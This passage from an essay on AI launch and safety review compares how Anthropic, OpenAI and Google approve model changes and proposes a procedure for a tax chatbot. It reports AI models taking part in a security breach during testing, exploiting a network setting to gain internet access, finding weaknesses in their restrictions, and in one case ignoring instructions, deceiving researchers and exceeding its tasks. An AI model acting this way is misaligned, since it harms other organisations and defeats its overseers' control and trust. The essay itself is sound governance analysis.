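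For the same reason, a large sample that leaves out one ordinary situation can miss a common fault. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made Claude Code worse in March and April 2026. One was supposed to clear Claude's old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing the reasoning on every turn after that, so Claude continued working without the reasoning behind its earlier choices.

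The change passed several human and automated code reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic's staff. Few of those checks would have included a user returning after a break. Two unrelated experiments also hid the bug in many of the versions staff used. Anthropic took more than a week to find it.

In another change, Anthropic instructed Claude to keep its final answers under 100 words unless a task needed more. Anthropic tested this for several weeks and found no decline, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3 percent drop for two models. If a model normally solves 80 percent of its tasks, detecting a fall to 77 percent takes about 2,800 tasks for each version. Running both versions on the same tasks would reduce that number, as it does for the IS score.

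In the remaining change, Anthropic lowered the default amount of thinking from high to medium because long delays made the program seem frozen. Its tests had shown slightly less intelligence and much faster answers, and it accepted that tradeoff. Users complained that Claude felt less intelligent, yet most of them left the setting at medium even after Anthropic made it easier to change. A company that looked only at settings would have concluded that they were content. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reported on the complaints on April 14, a week after Anthropic had reversed this change and six days before it had fixed the last of the three.

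### Harm that comes before the launch

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing were involved in a security breach at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*. No launch review could have prevented this harm to another company, because it occurred during the testing that was supposed to establish whether the models were safe.

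A ranking rule can't act outside the search engine, but an AI model with access to a computer and a network can. Testing the model's abilities may require giving it that access.

OpenAI responded by treating training and testing as risky in themselves. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also expanded its monitoring, which adds an estimated 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models.

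Under those rules, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of a possible problem, and staff should pause the work if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. That schedule leaves little time to spare, because the model that published its method found a weakness in its restrictions in only an hour.

On September 20, a research model that OpenAI was training exploited a network setting to get limited internet access. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家. OpenAI has since built a control that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order, so the slow part is now likely to be deciding to give the order.

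OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 18, 2026) says the company now considers it responsible to train frontier models with no live internet access. It also requires a safety review before a model moves from research to employee use, and again before public release. This differs substantially from Google's process, in which the main decision comes at the end.

### Why the process is still worth copying

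A company can keep most of Google's process for a chatbot that only answers questions, as long as it fixes the weak parts. An agent needs new controls before the process starts. Four features of Google's approach would be hard to replace in either case: a written standard, different kinds of evidence, gradual release to users, and a requirement that someone make the decision.

The written standard lets people object to a change even when every available number looks good. Lambert writes that researchers are used to improving measurable scores, so they easily come to trust those scores over things they can't measure. He argues that every leading AI company should publish a document like OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. The Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o. Testers who sensed that something was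 off could in principle have pointed to a rule the model was breaking, which is a stronger objection than a bad feeling about a popular product.

Different kinds of evidence help because each can catch what the others miss. If three checks each miss 20 percent of serious faults, and their mistakes are independent, all three will miss only 0.8 percent:

0.20 × 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.008

But if all three miss the same faults, the figure is still 20 percent. Anthropic ran many checks on the forgetful version of Claude Code, but many of them shared a blind spot. Google's raters and users are more independent of each other because they tend to make different mistakes.

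Outsiders can also add some independence. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) lists protection against blind spots as one reason to invite them. They usually can't see private conversations, but OpenAI tried its replay method with WildChat, a public collection of chats, instead. The forecasts were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when OpenAI used its own recent conversations. An outside auditor could therefore roughly check a company's forecasts without access to its users' messages.

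Gradual exposure worked reasonably well for OpenAI's long-running model. Limited use inside the company revealed several kinds of failure that existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, added monitoring and restored access for a limited group. When it replayed a small set of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor.

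There is also a case for making someone responsible for the decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders accept or reject its recommendations, and a board committee oversees their decisions. If the leaders reject a recommendation and turn out to be wrong, it should at least be clear who rejected it.

OpenAI had most of this process in April 2025 and still launched a sycophantic model. The process did produce a warning, but OpenAI had no rule for what to do when a warning conflicted with good metrics. A better process can include one.

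### An adapted procedure

The tax company could approve its new model in this order:

1. **Contain the model before testing it.** Engineers cut it off from the internet and real tax systems, monitor what it does, and practice shutting it down. Someone other than the team that built the model approves the first test.
2. **Write down the standard and the limits.** The company describes good answers and acceptable actions, names the person who will decide, and sets the results that would stop the launch, all before anyone sees a score.
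3. **Run the blocking checks.** These cover false tax filings, leaks of private data, deception, sycophancy and attempts to get around restrictions. A failure ends the process until the company has fixed the model and repeated all the checks, since a fix for one fault can cause another. If the model can identify most of the tests, the company has to make them more realistic before it counts a pass.
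4. **Replay recent conversations.** The old and new models answer the same questions, and accountants judge a random sample as well as the cases where the two models disagree most. The company records how often it expects each kind of error after launch.
5. **Let experts use the model and object.** Anyone who objects gives examples. The team has to answer in writing before a single customer gets the model.
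6. **Release it to staff, then volunteers, then a growing share of users.** Staff use the same version that customers will get, including its settings and tools.
7. **Decide at each stage whether to continue.** The named person signs the decision and records the reasons. The old model stays ready, and the company rehearses switching back to it.
8. **Compare the results with the forecasts.** Large errors mean that the next launch needs better tests, even if this one went well.

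When a replay involves tools, the company shouldn't let the model submit real forms, but it can have software imitate the tax office's replies. OpenAI did something similar with 120,000 records of its employees' work with coding agents. It had another model imitate the tools, using the original files and a database of earlier tool responses. The imitated sessions became almost impossible to distinguish from real ones.

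*Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes a faster version at Nubank, a digital bank. Nubank could run 100 simulated customer conversations in under ten minutes. Before any customer used the system, the simulations revealed that one setup lacked the component that reads a model's tool requests. But whenever a tool could have changed anything real, it returned a made-up reply, so the simulations couldn't show how the bank's systems would respond or what lasting effects an action would have. Nubank then ran tests on real customers.

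The tax company would have the same gap. It could make its live trial safer by holding each form for 24 hours before sending it, so that the user or an accountant can cancel it while it can still be stopped. Near the filing deadline, when there may not be time for this delay, the company could require an accountant's approval instead.

The rule about objections has to require action, or people will answer them with a sentence and carry on. Suppose a tester says the new model approves doubtful business expenses too easily. The team can run a test that could prove the tester right, change the model, or not use it for questions about expenses. It can't just reply that users preferred the new model in an A/B test, because people who want to deduct a holiday will prefer a model that approves it. The guide to conflicting results for launch reviews applies here, except that when an error could be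 serious and hard to reverse, the launch waits until someone has resolved the conflict.

Letting a tester's objection hold up a launch will sometimes delay good updates. A tester who objects to everything could hold up every launch, so the decision-maker should be able to overrule an objection after the team has answered it. The decision-maker's own targets shouldn't include daily users or revenue.

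The size of each release stage should depend on how rare a failure the company needs to find:

| Share of users | Conversations a day | Expected failures a day at 1 in 5,000 | Days needed for a 95 percent chance of including a 1-in-200,000 failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 10,000 | 2 | 60 |
| 1 percent | 100,000 | 20 | 6 |
| 10 percent | 1,000,000 | 200 | 0.6 |

A week at 1 percent would therefore be a sensible minimum for this chatbot, and an extra day at 0.1 percent would add very little. These figures hold only if someone or something examines every conversation and recognizes the failure, and if failures happen at random. For example, a week of testing in November won't reveal a mistake that the new model makes only with forms due in April.

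### How current practice compares

AI companies now do many of these things, though most of the evidence comes from their own accounts. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, first to selected customers and then to people on its more expensive plans. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers difficult prompts, the model's reasoning about being tested, forecasts from replays of employees' coding sessions, and outside evaluations by the UK's AI Security Institute and Apollo Research. This evidence is much broader than what OpenAI described for GPT-4o in 2025.

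The Insider's *OpenAI выпустила GPT‑6 Astra* reports that in an internal test modeled on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never exceeded its authority, even without its usual safeguards, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48 percent of cases. An improvement that large is unlikely to be luck. But even zero failures in 300 trials would be compatible with a true failure rate of 1 percent. OpenAI also knew about this kind of failure when it prepared Astra, so the result is weaker evidence about failures nobody has seen yet.

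OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October and expected it to be a major improvement, particularly at working without human help. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the model ignored instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and went beyond its assigned tasks. In November, OpenAI said it was holding the model back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, which suggests it may still release some version.

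The decision is the best public example of a behavioral problem outweighing better capabilities, as OpenAI promised after the GPT-4o episode. It was probably easier than the 2025 decision, though, because deceiving researchers is plainly unacceptable and OpenAI was already under pressure after the July breach. A model that users love and a few testers distrust would be a harder test of the new process. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have said that it requires a written answer to testers' objections.

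Anthropic's reforms concern quality more than danger. After the 2025 bugs, it promised more sensitive tests and continuous checks on its live systems. Yet in spring 2026 its tests again failed at first to reproduce what users were reporting. This time the faults came from changes to the product rather than from the servers that run the models. Anthropic has now promised to have more staff use the public version, to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions, and to add a waiting period and a gradual release for any change that might make the model less intelligent.

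OpenAI has also begun to use safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines these as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have used them for years. In a launch review, people can approve a change because the tests found nothing wrong, but a safety case requires the company to explain why the tests would have found a problem if one existed, which a clean run of 15,000 prompts does not show.

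OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines applied only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. By November, it said it had introduced safety cases and required stronger evidence of good behavior throughout training.

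OpenAI's formal rules still focus on public release in some respects. The risk process in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, covers externally released models, but internal ones only "in some cases". The November account extends safety reviews to every stage, but says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" review the resulting decisions. That review should be mandatory before a model's first test with access to real tools if the model can break into another company's systems during testing.
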